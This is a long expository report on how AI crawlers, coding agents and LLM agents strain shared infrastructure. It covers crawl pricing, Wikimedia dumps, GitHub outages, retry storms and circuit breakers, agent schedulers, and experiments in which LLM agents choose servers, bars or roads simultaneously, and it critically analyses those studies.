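Cloudflare introduced a marketplace called Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the site can respond with a price. If the crawler agrees to pay, it gets the page and Cloudflare passes the money to the site's owner. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced a broader tool to let its customers charge chosen visitors, human or automated, for pages, datasets and APIs, as *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reported.

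Even a low price can matter to a heavy user. If PatronView charged a tenth of a cent per page, Amazon would owe $117 a day for its crawler's visits and would have reason to crawl only pages that had changed. Base's minimum gas price works the same way. But a flat price per page is the same in quiet and busy hours, and the same for a page stored nearby as for one fetched from a central data centre.

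Paid access requires website owners to set prices and vendors to agree to pay them. It also depends on sites reliably identifying AI crawlers and agents, because a vendor that refuses to pay can either go without the pages or collect them in disguise. If many vendors disguise their collection, those that pay have higher costs than their competitors, and sites still have to run their blocking systems.

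Negotiated licences are an alternative to charging by the page. Yelp sells one, and Wikimedia offers paid access through Wikimedia Enterprise. In November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged Google, OpenAI and others to stop scraping and pay for that service. *Mining the commons* argues that AI companies had until then left small donors to subsidise the training of commercial models. Wikimedia has since pursued licensing deals to recover some of its costs.

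### Shared datasets

A site can also publish its content as one large download. If ten vendors each crawl a million pages a month, the site answers ten million requests. If they all use the download instead, the site prepares it once and serves it ten times, or not at all if another organisation hosts it.

Wikimedia has long offered such copies, called dumps, of Wikipedia's text. But the Wikipedia editor HaeB, replying to Mueller and colleagues' article, pointed out that there had been no public dump of the media files on Wikimedia Commons for more than a decade. These were the files that scrapers were downloading heavily. HaeB thought Wikimedia was concentrating on enforcement without giving people an acceptable way to get the files.

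Wikimedia's revised rules for bots allowed at most two simultaneous media downloads and a total speed of 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. If Wikimedia's 144 million media files averaged two megabytes each, a crawler following these rules would need almost three years to copy them. A company training a model is unlikely to wait that long. A Wikimedia product manager said the foundation was considering new dumps as well as speed-limited access.

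Dumps alone would not end the scraping. Mueller replied that bots also took material that was already in dumps or available through Wikimedia Enterprise. The bots' operators want one tool that works on every website, and using Wikimedia's dumps would mean writing software for just one site.

The site or another organisation has to produce the dataset, and vendors have to choose it over crawling. Unlike signatures or payments, this remedy does not put cooperative vendors at a disadvantage, because downloading can be cheaper for them too. If four of the ten vendors switch, the site avoids the four million requests they would have made, whatever the other six do. But a dataset published once a month does not help a fetcher retrieving today's news or an agent booking a table.

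## Coding agents, rate limits and compute

Coding agents store their work on code-hosting sites, send requests to AI models, and run tests on computers they may share with other agents. The owners of these services mostly want the agents' business, unlike many of the websites that block crawlers. But they have difficulty supplying enough capacity and keeping a brief shortage from becoming a long outage.

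### GitHub's growth

Agents from many vendors share capacity on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. Programmers use Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot to change code stored there, and each change can start automatic tests on GitHub's computers.

In October 2025 GitHub started work on a tenfold increase in capacity. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to plan for a thirtyfold increase, its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote in an April post, *An update on GitHub availability*. The main reason was that the use of coding agents had accelerated sharply since late December.

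Demand kept growing, with monthly commits (saved sets of changes) rising from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. These totals do not separate agents' commits from people's, but human programmers alone are unlikely to have doubled their output in four months.

An agent's routine work can also strain many systems at once. A single pull request, a proposal to change a project's code, can involve code storage, permission checks, tests, search, notifications and several databases. By August GitHub had added more than three million processor cores and installed as much hardware in its existing data centres as their power supply allowed. It was moving the rest of its load to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

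### Outages from load and outages from faults

GitHub's monthly reports (2026) describe 38 incidents between April and August. Load was the main cause of six and contributed to another six. More than half of the incidents came from other faults and changes.

| Month | Load | Load combined with a fault or change | Failure at a supplier | Other faults and changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
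| May | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| June | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| July | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| August | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

Many of the faults were unrelated to agents. In May, for example, GitHub's automatic account review suspended an account that GitHub's testing service needed, so no new test runs could start for about an hour and a half.

Some incidents are hard to classify, such as GitHub's on 6 August. GitHub was installing a harmless update that briefly took some computers out of service, and the remaining ones, already near their limits, failed under the extra work. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes this pattern, in which one failure makes others more likely. If three servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 70, the loss of one leaves the other two with 105 each.

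GitHub called the outage of 17 August a capacity failure and said that no code or configuration change had caused it, while ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* attributed it to a wrong setting. Both explanations can be true, because a setting can be wrong for months before traffic grows enough to expose it. GitHub wrote in its August report that one component had reached its limit and did not expand, and it listed corrections to the rules for automatic expansion.

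Outages caused by load had a median length of almost seven hours, compared with about 1 hour 40 minutes for those in the last column of the table. Six cases is a small sample, but the difference is plausible because engineers can often reverse a faulty change soon after they find it, whereas an overloaded service has a backlog to clear while new work keeps arriving.

Automated traffic other than coding agents also strained GitHub. On 27 April, scrapers spread their requests across more than 600,000 internet addresses to avoid GitHub's rate limits and overloaded its search system. At the worst point, up to 65% of some kinds of search failed. On 8 June, automated traffic from signed-out users caused about 17% of signed-out requests to the affected pages to time out. Signed-in users were unaffected because GitHub served signed-out users from separate servers.

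The problems continued into the autumn. Oleksy's *GitHub availability report* (2026) lists two incidents in September but eight in October. Pingoru's *Increased timeouts due to surge in anonymous users* (2026) records further trouble with anonymous traffic on 8 and 9 November.

### Retry storms and metastable failure

On 17 August, retries slowed the recovery. A new peak in traffic overloaded part of one data centre, and users' programs could no longer log in reliably. A bug in some client software then greatly multiplied the requests to one login service. Most services recovered after engineers shut down the saturated equipment and blocked the requests that were setting off retries. The engineers then let traffic return gradually to avoid another overload.

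Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original surge has passed if failed requests also use capacity. Suppose a service can do 100 units of work a second. A successful request takes one unit, and a failed one takes half a unit because the server starts work on it before the client gives up. The service receives 80 new requests each second, and clients retry every failed request one second later.

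If the service receives A attempts in a second, with A between 100 and 200, and completes S of them, then S + ½(A − S) = 100, so S = 200 − A. In the next second it receives the 80 new requests plus the A − S failures, or 2A − 120 attempts in total. The number of attempts therefore stays the same if A is 120, falls if A is lower, and rises if A is higher.

| Second | Attempts after a surge to 110 | Completed | Attempts after a surge to 130 | Completed |
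|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 130 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 0 |

Both surges last one second, and ordinary demand stays 20% below capacity. The service recovers from the smaller surge within two seconds, but from the larger one only if somebody intervenes.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern metastable failure. Its distinguishing feature, according to *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025), is that a system's output stays low after the shock that reduced it has ended. In an ordinary overload, output recovers once demand falls.

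Bronson and colleagues note that a system's history gives no warning of such a failure. In the example, the service completes all 80 requests on every normal day, so its records do not reveal the threshold at 120. These failures occur at more than one company. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports and attributed to such failures at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade.

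Adding capacity also helps much less after the failure than before it. With 125 units a second instead of 100, the service would have completed 120 of the 130 attempts and returned to normal. By the fifth second, it faces 280 attempts, which take 140 units even if they all fail, so adding the same 25 units then is not enough unless the operator gets rid of the retries first.

### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

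One remedy is to make failed requests use less of a service's capacity. If refusing a request in the example used no capacity, the service would complete 100 attempts every second and the larger surge would shrink from 130 to 110, then 90, then 80. GitHub moved toward this by making about 97% of its API rate-limit decisions at the gateway where requests enter. Refusals there no longer take time from the servers that do the main work.

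Clients can also wait before retrying. With exponential backoff, which Jacobson and Karels used in TCP, a client might wait one second after its first failure, two after its second and four after its third. But if 1,000 agents fail at the same moment and follow this schedule, they also retry together. Engineers therefore add a random delay, called jitter. If each of the 1,000 agents picks a wait between zero and four seconds at random, about 250 retry each second.

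Backoff works only if the client recognises that its request was refused. On 5 May, GitHub was starting extra virtual machines when its requests hit an internal rate limit. The limit produced an unexpected response code, so the software did not back off.

*Good Retry, Bad Retry* explains that during a long outage, backoff postpones the extra load from retries but doesn't remove it. Suppose 80 new requests arrive every second and clients try each one up to four times. If every attempt fails, the service eventually receives 320 attempts a second, however long clients wait between them.

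A retry budget limits that total. One suggestion, from slides at a 2018 USENIX conference, is to let retries make up at most 10% of a client's outgoing requests. In the example, 80 new requests would then allow about nine retries. In the second after the surge to 130, the service would receive 89 attempts and complete them all. But about 51 of the 60 failed requests would not be retried, and their users would see an error.

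After the August outages, GitHub began applying retry limits and budgets to calls between its own services, but it cannot build them into another vendor's agent. A vendor whose agent gives up after one failure may look less reliable than a rival whose agent keeps trying, so vendors have a reason to allow many retries.

A software circuit breaker temporarily stops requests to a failing service. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one for coding agents that use AI models. Once it has counted at least 20 requests, it opens if at least half of recent requests have failed. While it is open, it rejects every request immediately. After ten seconds it lets one request through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the breaker stays open.

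Unlike a trading halt, this breaker protects one service from one group of clients, while other clients carry on. Work that has piled up could still cause a burst when requests resume, so HIVEMIND also reduces the number of requests it allows at once.

On 26 August, a GitHub database became overloaded, and the system that runs tests had no automatic breaker. Engineers slowed incoming work by hand, at first setting the limits slightly too high. They then had to raise traffic gradually as the database recovered. GitHub has since said it will add a breaker that acts when the database shows signs of stress.

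### Limits on requests and tokens

Companies that sell access to AI models usually limit how many requests and tokens a customer can use per minute. A token is a piece of text averaging roughly four characters. With a limit of 60 requests and 100,000 tokens a minute, an agent whose requests average 1,000 tokens reaches the request limit first, after using only 60,000 tokens. If its requests average 5,000 tokens, it reaches the token limit first, after 20 requests. During a task, a coding agent often goes from reaching the request limit first to reaching the token limit first, because each request usually includes the conversation so far.

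A customer who exceeds a limit gets an error, often with the number of seconds to wait. This is more useful than a lost packet, which doesn't indicate when a TCP sender should try again. But agents that receive the same waiting time still need to add random delays (jitter) so they don't all retry at once.

Separate limits for each customer work somewhat like fair queueing on the Internet, since one customer's agents cannot easily use up another's allowance. Agents working for the same customer compete for its allowance instead. The provider can still run short of capacity if too many customers use their full allowances at once.

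A limit can also cause an outage if the operator applies it to the wrong group. On 9 April, a bug at GitHub caused a rate limit meant for one customer's installation of an app to apply to everyone. A software update had also increased some requests three- to fourfold, so traffic reached the shared limit sooner. A second bug kept the limit in force after it should have ended. About 84% of new sessions with Copilot's coding agent were delayed, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds.

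### HIVEMIND and one customer's agents

On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 Claude Code agents at once through a single Anthropic account. Three failed partway through their tasks, two because their connections broke and one because of a server error. Each had used about 45,000 tokens, so about 135,000 tokens of work was lost. According to the researchers, the service had enough capacity to handle all 11 agents one after another, and starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

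They do not report testing that claim. The three errors were connection failures rather than rate-limit refusals, and all the traffic passed through one proxy, a program that relays requests, so the bottleneck may have been the proxy instead of Anthropic's service.

HIVEMIND, another proxy between the agents and the model, decides when to send each request. It limits how many requests are in progress at once, tracks the provider's limits, and retries failed requests without involving the agent. It adjusts the number in progress as TCP does, treating errors and long delays as signs of congestion. It can also cap each agent's tokens and put urgent tasks first.

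The researchers tested it with simulated agents and a mock server.

| Simulated workload | Agents that died without HIVEMIND | Agents that died with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 0% | 0% |
| 10 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 20 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 50 agents | 100% | 0% |
| 11 agents, with random errors | 73% | 18% |
| 20 agents, with random errors and a lower request limit | 100% | 10% |
| 10 agents, with sudden delays | 100% | 0% |

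Agyemang and colleagues summarise the results as failure rates of 72–100% without scheduling once agents had to compete, and 0–18% with it.

Further tests on the workload with 11 agents switched off parts of HIVEMIND. With only the limit on simultaneous requests active, nine agents (81.8%) died. With everything except retries, seven died. With everything except the limit on simultaneous requests, none died. Agents therefore survived mainly because HIVEMIND retried their failed requests.

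The design of the simulation partly explains this. The researchers built the agents to stop at the first error they could not recover from, and without HIVEMIND the agents could not retry. The researchers did not compare HIVEMIND with agents that each back off and retry on their own, as many software libraries already allow. Agyemang and colleagues argue that such agents would all retry at the same time and hit the limit again, but they did not test this, and adding random delays (jitter) would reduce the problem.

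The simulation was also harsher than the incident that inspired it. Without scheduling, eight of the 11 simulated agents failed, compared with three of the 11 real ones. With HIVEMIND fully enabled, the failure rate for the same workload was 18% in the main comparison but zero in the test of HIVEMIND's individual components, so results can vary considerably between runs.

The only tests with real models used small ones running locally. All ten agents finished with or without HIVEMIND because the local servers queued excess requests. These tests show that HIVEMIND's proxy adds less than three milliseconds of delay per request, but not that it prevents failures on a commercial service.

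HIVEMIND also depends on one owner routing all the agents' traffic through it. If two companies each installed a copy, neither copy would have information about the other's queue. Each could still slow down after errors, as TCP senders do, but no one has tested whether the companies' customers would then get fair shares of an overloaded provider's capacity.

### ToolSched and agents on one computer

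Coding agents also compete for memory and processors when they run programs on the same machine. A small team may share a server and run each member's agents in separate containers, which keep each task's files and programs apart. By default, an agent in one container can't detect agents in the others. If its program runs out of memory, the agent may see only that the command failed and try again, leaving less memory for everyone.

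*ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for such servers. Each agent sends its commands to ToolSched with an estimate of the memory, processor time and disk activity they need. ToolSched holds each command until the server has capacity to run it. To the agent, this looks the same as a slow command, so its behaviour need not change.

When too many programs share a processor, they all run more slowly, but a program that cannot get enough memory may crash. ToolSched therefore reserves memory for as long as a command runs and is more flexible about other resources.

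It also checks agents' estimates against what earlier commands used. If commands have typically needed half the memory that agents requested, it counts a request for two gigabytes as a request for one. When memory runs out, it stops the command that has most exceeded its estimate relative to its running time. It then restores the container's files if necessary and requeues the command with a larger estimate.

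This gives agents some reason to state their needs truthfully, because an agent that asks for too much waits longer and one that asks for too little is more likely to have its command stopped. Zou and colleagues did not test agents that deliberately misreport their needs to get ahead of others.

They ran 75 programming and system tasks on a computer with four gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total time |
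|---|---|---|
| No scheduling | 64 of 75 | 3,392 seconds |
| Reserving each task's peak needs in advance | 75 of 75 | 6,837 seconds |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 seconds |

Without scheduling, 11 tasks failed because memory peaks coincided, even though average memory use, excluding the failed tasks, was only about 15%. Reserving enough memory for every peak prevented failures but left most of the machine idle and doubled the time. ToolSched raised average memory use to about 37%.

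Four gigabytes is not much for 75 tasks, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a larger machine. Still, ToolSched could serve agents from different vendors without the vendors' cooperation, because the computer's owner can require every command to pass through the scheduler.

### How providers ration compute

Model providers also have to divide computing power among customers when it is scarce. They cannot add capacity quickly, because they need chips, buildings and electricity. In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that demand for a new image generator was "melting" the company's processors, and OpenAI temporarily limited requests.

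Coding agents put particular strain on subscriptions with a flat monthly fee. A user can run five agents instead of one at no extra charge until they reach a limit, so this is another case of the commons problem. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Claude subscribers, to take effect in late August. It said some people were running Claude Code continuously, and it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

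In April 2026, GitHub stopped accepting new customers for several Copilot plans and tightened usage limits for existing ones. Joe Binder, a vice-president of product, said that long sessions with several agents working in parallel regularly used "far more resources" than the plans had allowed for (*GitHub pauses Copilot sign-ups as AI coding drives up compute demand*, 2026). The freeze covered the Pro, Pro+ and Student plans, and GitHub also removed Anthropic's Opus models from cheaper plans, according to Zhang (2026), in *GitHub Pauses Copilot Signups as AI Agents Overwhelm Infrastructure*.

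A weekly cap reduces total use but does little about peaks, since subscribers can use their whole allowance when demand is highest. Prices that vary with time or speed address peaks more directly. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut its API prices by up to 75% during off-peak hours, a discount it ended that September. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced "flex" processing, which costs less but is slower and sometimes unavailable, and it later added faster "priority" processing at a higher price.

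Off-peak discounts help only with work that can wait. An agent checking a large program overnight can use the cheaper hours, but one helping a programmer in real time usually cannot. Demand can also spike when the discount starts, as it does when restaurants release tables for booking.

Agents do not yet appear to bid against one another for model capacity. In all these schemes, the provider sets the prices and limits, and a person chooses the plan. An agent can at most choose among the models or speeds its owner allows. The nearest existing example of such bidding is between bots on Ethereum.

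HIVEMIND puts urgent tasks first without bidding, but it relies on the owner to label them. That can work inside one company, which gains nothing by marking every task as critical. Rival companies sharing a provider would each have reason to mark all their tasks as critical unless they had to pay more for it, as OpenAI's customers already do for priority processing.

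## Experiments in which agents choose at the same time

GitHub can slow incoming work when a database is struggling, and HIVEMIND can hold back one customer's requests until there is capacity. Neither method helps when agents must commit before anyone has counted the requests. Economists have studied this situation since the 1990s using the El Farol Bar problem, and in 2026 several researchers tested language models on it.

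### The El Farol bar problem

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, where Irish music on Thursday evenings was pleasant unless too many people came. Suppose 100 people are interested, and going is worthwhile only if fewer than 60 attend. They all decide at the same time, without talking to one another, and know only how many came in past weeks. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the usual payoffs, in which a person who goes gains something if attendance stays below the threshold and loses something otherwise.

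In the El Farol Bar problem, people choose at the same time whether to go to a bar that is too crowded if more than 60% of them go. A forecast that everybody shares proves wrong, because they all go or all stay away. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) explain that attendance fluctuated around the 60% threshold in early computer simulations, where simulated people tried out forecasting rules and judged them by results. In their own experiment, with 20 agents that could talk to one another, attendance settled slightly above the threshold.

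In the early simulations, the bar stays usable because people make different forecasts of attendance. The main worry about language models is therefore that their forecasts may all be similar.

### Three or four agents against coin flips

In February 2026 Mori and Johnson reported 43 runs of the problem, in which three or four agents shared a service with room for one or two. Each agent was told the number of agents, the capacity and the total demand in the last five to ten rounds. It scored a point if it made a request and there was room for everyone who did, or if it held back and the service was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents' goal was to score as much as possible over 30 to 100 rounds.

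When four agents shared a service with room for two, larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had requested access at random with probability 1/2 (the service's capacity divided by the number of agents), they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

The models are old. The larger ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The comparison between the two groups is also uncontrolled, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, because the runs differed in other ways. For example, some runs reversed 15% of the agents' choices at random, and agents received different "personalities" in their prompts.

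Those personalities had a large effect. In runs with one place and three agents using larger models, Mori and Johnson gave every agent the same personality.

| Agents in the group | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefer to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Random, requesting a third of the time | 25.9% (calculated) |
| Random, requesting half the time | 50% (calculated) |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Expect recent patterns to continue | 81% |
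| Optimistic about crowding | 89% |

Changing a few words in the prompt changed overload by 64 percentage points, while larger and smaller models differed by only 19 points. If the larger models happened to include more optimistic models, that alone could explain the 19-point difference.

The random benchmark also suits an operator who wants to avoid overload better than it suits an agent trying to score points. Suppose four agents share two places and each of the other three makes a request with probability p. If the fourth agent makes a request, it scores when at most one of the others does. If it holds back, it scores only when all three make requests. The two choices are equally good when

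(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives a p of about 0.65. Four independent agents that each make requests 65% of the time overload the service in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to this, so the scoring rule may explain it without any herding. Mori and Johnson make a similar point about three agents and one place, where the highest-scoring random strategy is to request half the time, which causes overload in 50% of rounds.

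The larger models' overload rate of 72.5% is well above what the scoring rule would explain, but it is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. At least three of the four agents must make requests to overload a round, so the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Mori and Johnson sorted their agents into three behavioural types, and put 19 of the 20 agents from the larger-model runs with four agents into a type whose members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. Those 19 agents would have raised the type's average above 21% even if its other members had never taken part in an overload. The 72.5% and 21% figures can both be right only if they come from different runs.

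### Seven small models and a changing capacity

Neil Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, from March 2026, varied the capacity from one to six places, shared by seven agents. The agents used six small models from OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia families. Even the largest, with 410 million parameters, was far too small to reason about the game.

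The models only had to continue a list of numbers. Each received the recent totals, such as "3, 1, 2, 4", and assigned a probability to each possible next total. Separate code added up the probabilities of the totals that would fit within capacity. If the sum was 70%, an agent that followed its model made a request with probability 70%, and one that did the opposite made a request with probability 30%. Most agents were in between, and in some versions they adjusted how closely they followed the model as they won or lost.

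Johnson compared five populations.

| Population | How Johnson obtained the result |
|---|---|
| 1. Independent coin flips at rate C/N | Calculated |
| 2. Identical models that learn | Calculated |
| 3. Different models that do not learn | 20 simulations of 500 rounds for each capacity |
| 4. Different models that learn | Same |
| 5. Different models that learn and form groups | Same |

When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the first population had the least overload. When there were more places, the fourth and fifth populations had the least, with almost no overload once places were plentiful. Johnson concluded that diversity and learning increase overload when places are scarce and reduce it when they are plentiful.

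However, the first population had an unfair advantage. Johnson labels it "identical LLMs", but it contains no language models. Its agents are programmed to make requests at rate C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so their average demand always equals capacity. The other agents never received the capacity or the number of agents, although the code used the capacity to interpret their forecasts.

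A calculation without any models shows how much this could matter. The second column below gives the overload rate for seven agents that make requests at rate C/N. The third gives the rate for seven agents that ignore capacity and each toss a fair coin to decide whether to make a request.

| Places for seven agents | Requests at rate C/N | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
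| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse with up to three places and better with four or more, the same crossover Johnson found. Coin flips involve no learning and no differences between agents, and they produce an average demand of three or four places however many are available. Johnson's fifth population behaved rather like this. It overloaded the service in 91.5% of rounds when there was one place, and its average demand stayed at three or four when places were plentiful. So the crossover may largely reflect agents' failure to match their demand to capacity.

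Given this objection, the claim that diversity causes overload under scarcity is unsupported. It relies on comparing different models with coin flips, because Johnson did not run a population of identical models without learning. Among the populations that learned, the one with identical models did worst under scarcity. This suggests that diversity helped, though one of those results comes from a calculation and the other from a simulation.

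The finding about learning is more reliable because the third and fourth populations used the same models. Learning increased overload when places were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. The effect of forming groups also comes from a fair comparison. In a test with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when there were places for 40% of the agents, and increased it by about 9 points when there were places for 67%. Because the models stayed the same, neither comparison tests intelligence in the usual sense.

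Johnson also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" while the system fails. When the service had one place, agents in the fifth population that followed their models' forecasts won 84% of rounds. But the service was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and an agent could win those rounds only by staying away. Most of these wins therefore went to agents that got nothing from the service.

Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to use "identical cheap firmware". This would work only if the firmware set the right request rate and gave each car a separate source of randomness. If the identical firmware learned from experience, the cars would be like the second population, which was the worst of the five.

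### Sixteen agents and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari gave each of 16 agents one job to complete before a deadline. In every round, each agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two.

In the simplest test, both servers worked normally and the agents used GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 12 groups behaved identically.

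| Round | Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The ten agents refused in the first round saw that B had been idle, so they all went there. B could serve only two of them, and the other eight returned to A. The last two jobs finished in the fourth round, and jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average. When the researchers hid the request counts, refused agents mostly tried A again, and the average wait fell to 0.83 rounds. If the agents had split perfectly between A and B, it would have been 0.5.

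The same counts were also useful in another test, which involved an outage. A was out of service for two rounds and then recovered, but the official status report was two rounds old and still showed it as unavailable. Agents that could see the counts could tell that A was working again once a request to it had succeeded. In one version of this test with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, agents missed 20% of deadlines when they could see the counts and 74% when they could not.

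Ezaki and his colleagues then examined what happens after such a discovery. They set up a final round with nine jobs left and gave all nine agents a record of one successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
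| 6 | 3 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

If all nine agents choose A, each has a six-in-nine chance of success, but any one agent could switch to B and be certain to succeed. Nine agents choosing independently can complete 7.40 jobs on average if each picks A with about 74% probability.

None of the five models tested reached 7.40 completed jobs. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88. Weak reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because Sol and Opus both reasoned before answering. Haiku still chose A every time when told that nine agents were competing.

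Crowding onto one server wastes capacity only when the other server could have done work that the crowded one cannot finish in time. In further tests with Luna and Haiku, this loss disappeared when only six jobs remained or when the agents had another round before the deadline.

### Different numbers for different agents

The most effective change was to add a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, so only the grouping differed.

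| Jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent almost the same share of its requests to A whether the agents had the same number (160 of 216) or different ones (158 of 216). In a separate test, Sol never chose B in the 150 cases where its number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of the 66 cases where its number was higher. Agents with different numbers therefore split between the two servers, while agents that shared a number mostly chose the same one: 17 of 24 groups all chose A, and the other seven sent most of their requests to B, which completed only two to four jobs.

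Haiku did not benefit, and Luna's small gain was not statistically significant. Opus refused a third of the requests that included a number, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

Explicit rules helped some of these models. When the researchers told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and let the rest decide freely, Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33 completed jobs. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the agents that were free to decide also chose B. When a rule told every agent where to go, Sol and Haiku always followed it and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. Chance still determined how many agents had a low number, so some groups sent too many or too few to B. Completing eight jobs every time would require someone to assign the agents to servers.

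An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows that the way the numbers differ matters. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of four agents tried to get a third of their members to take part in an activity. Each prompt included an identifier of the kind software uses to label records. Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the identifier as a large number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

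When each agent had its own random identifier, the groups did about as well as they would have if each agent had chosen independently at random. When the agents shared one identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. A common type of identifier that begins with its time of creation caused a different failure. Each agent's identifier was different, but the researchers had generated them all in the same millisecond, so they began with the same digits and fell below the threshold. About 94% of agents took part instead of 33%.

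Telling agents to choose at random and independently reduced the problem, but between 61% and 69% of groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous. Labelling the number as a random seed worked much better. When each agent had its own seed, Sol, Luna and Gemini took part if the number was below a third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers. Having software supply a fresh random number is therefore more dependable than asking a model to behave randomly.

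### Warnings and other shared signals

Agents in the server experiment received identical prompts apart from the added numbers. Real users' agents have different instructions and histories, which might spread their choices without the numbers. However, different histories were not enough to do this in an experiment on traffic.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had 50 agents using GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If n of N travellers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80 × n/N minutes, so everyone travels for 60 minutes when they split evenly. Each agent could see its own recent choices and travel times, and in most versions all 50 also received the same daily message.

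| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, much like the agents that moved between the servers. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the same road because they expected everyone else to leave it. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

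Warning only some agents led to shorter trips than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents received yesterday's travel times, the trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. Warning only some gave similar agents different reasons to act, as the different numbers did in the server experiment.

In groups of 20, people given the same warning stayed close to an even split between the roads, and their trips averaged 62 minutes. Some consistently followed the advice and others consistently avoided the recommended road, so their choices balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80. People who delegate to similar agents could do worse than those who choose for themselves, even if the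 average for everyone looks acceptable.

The warning's effect varied by model, adding only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced its time under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

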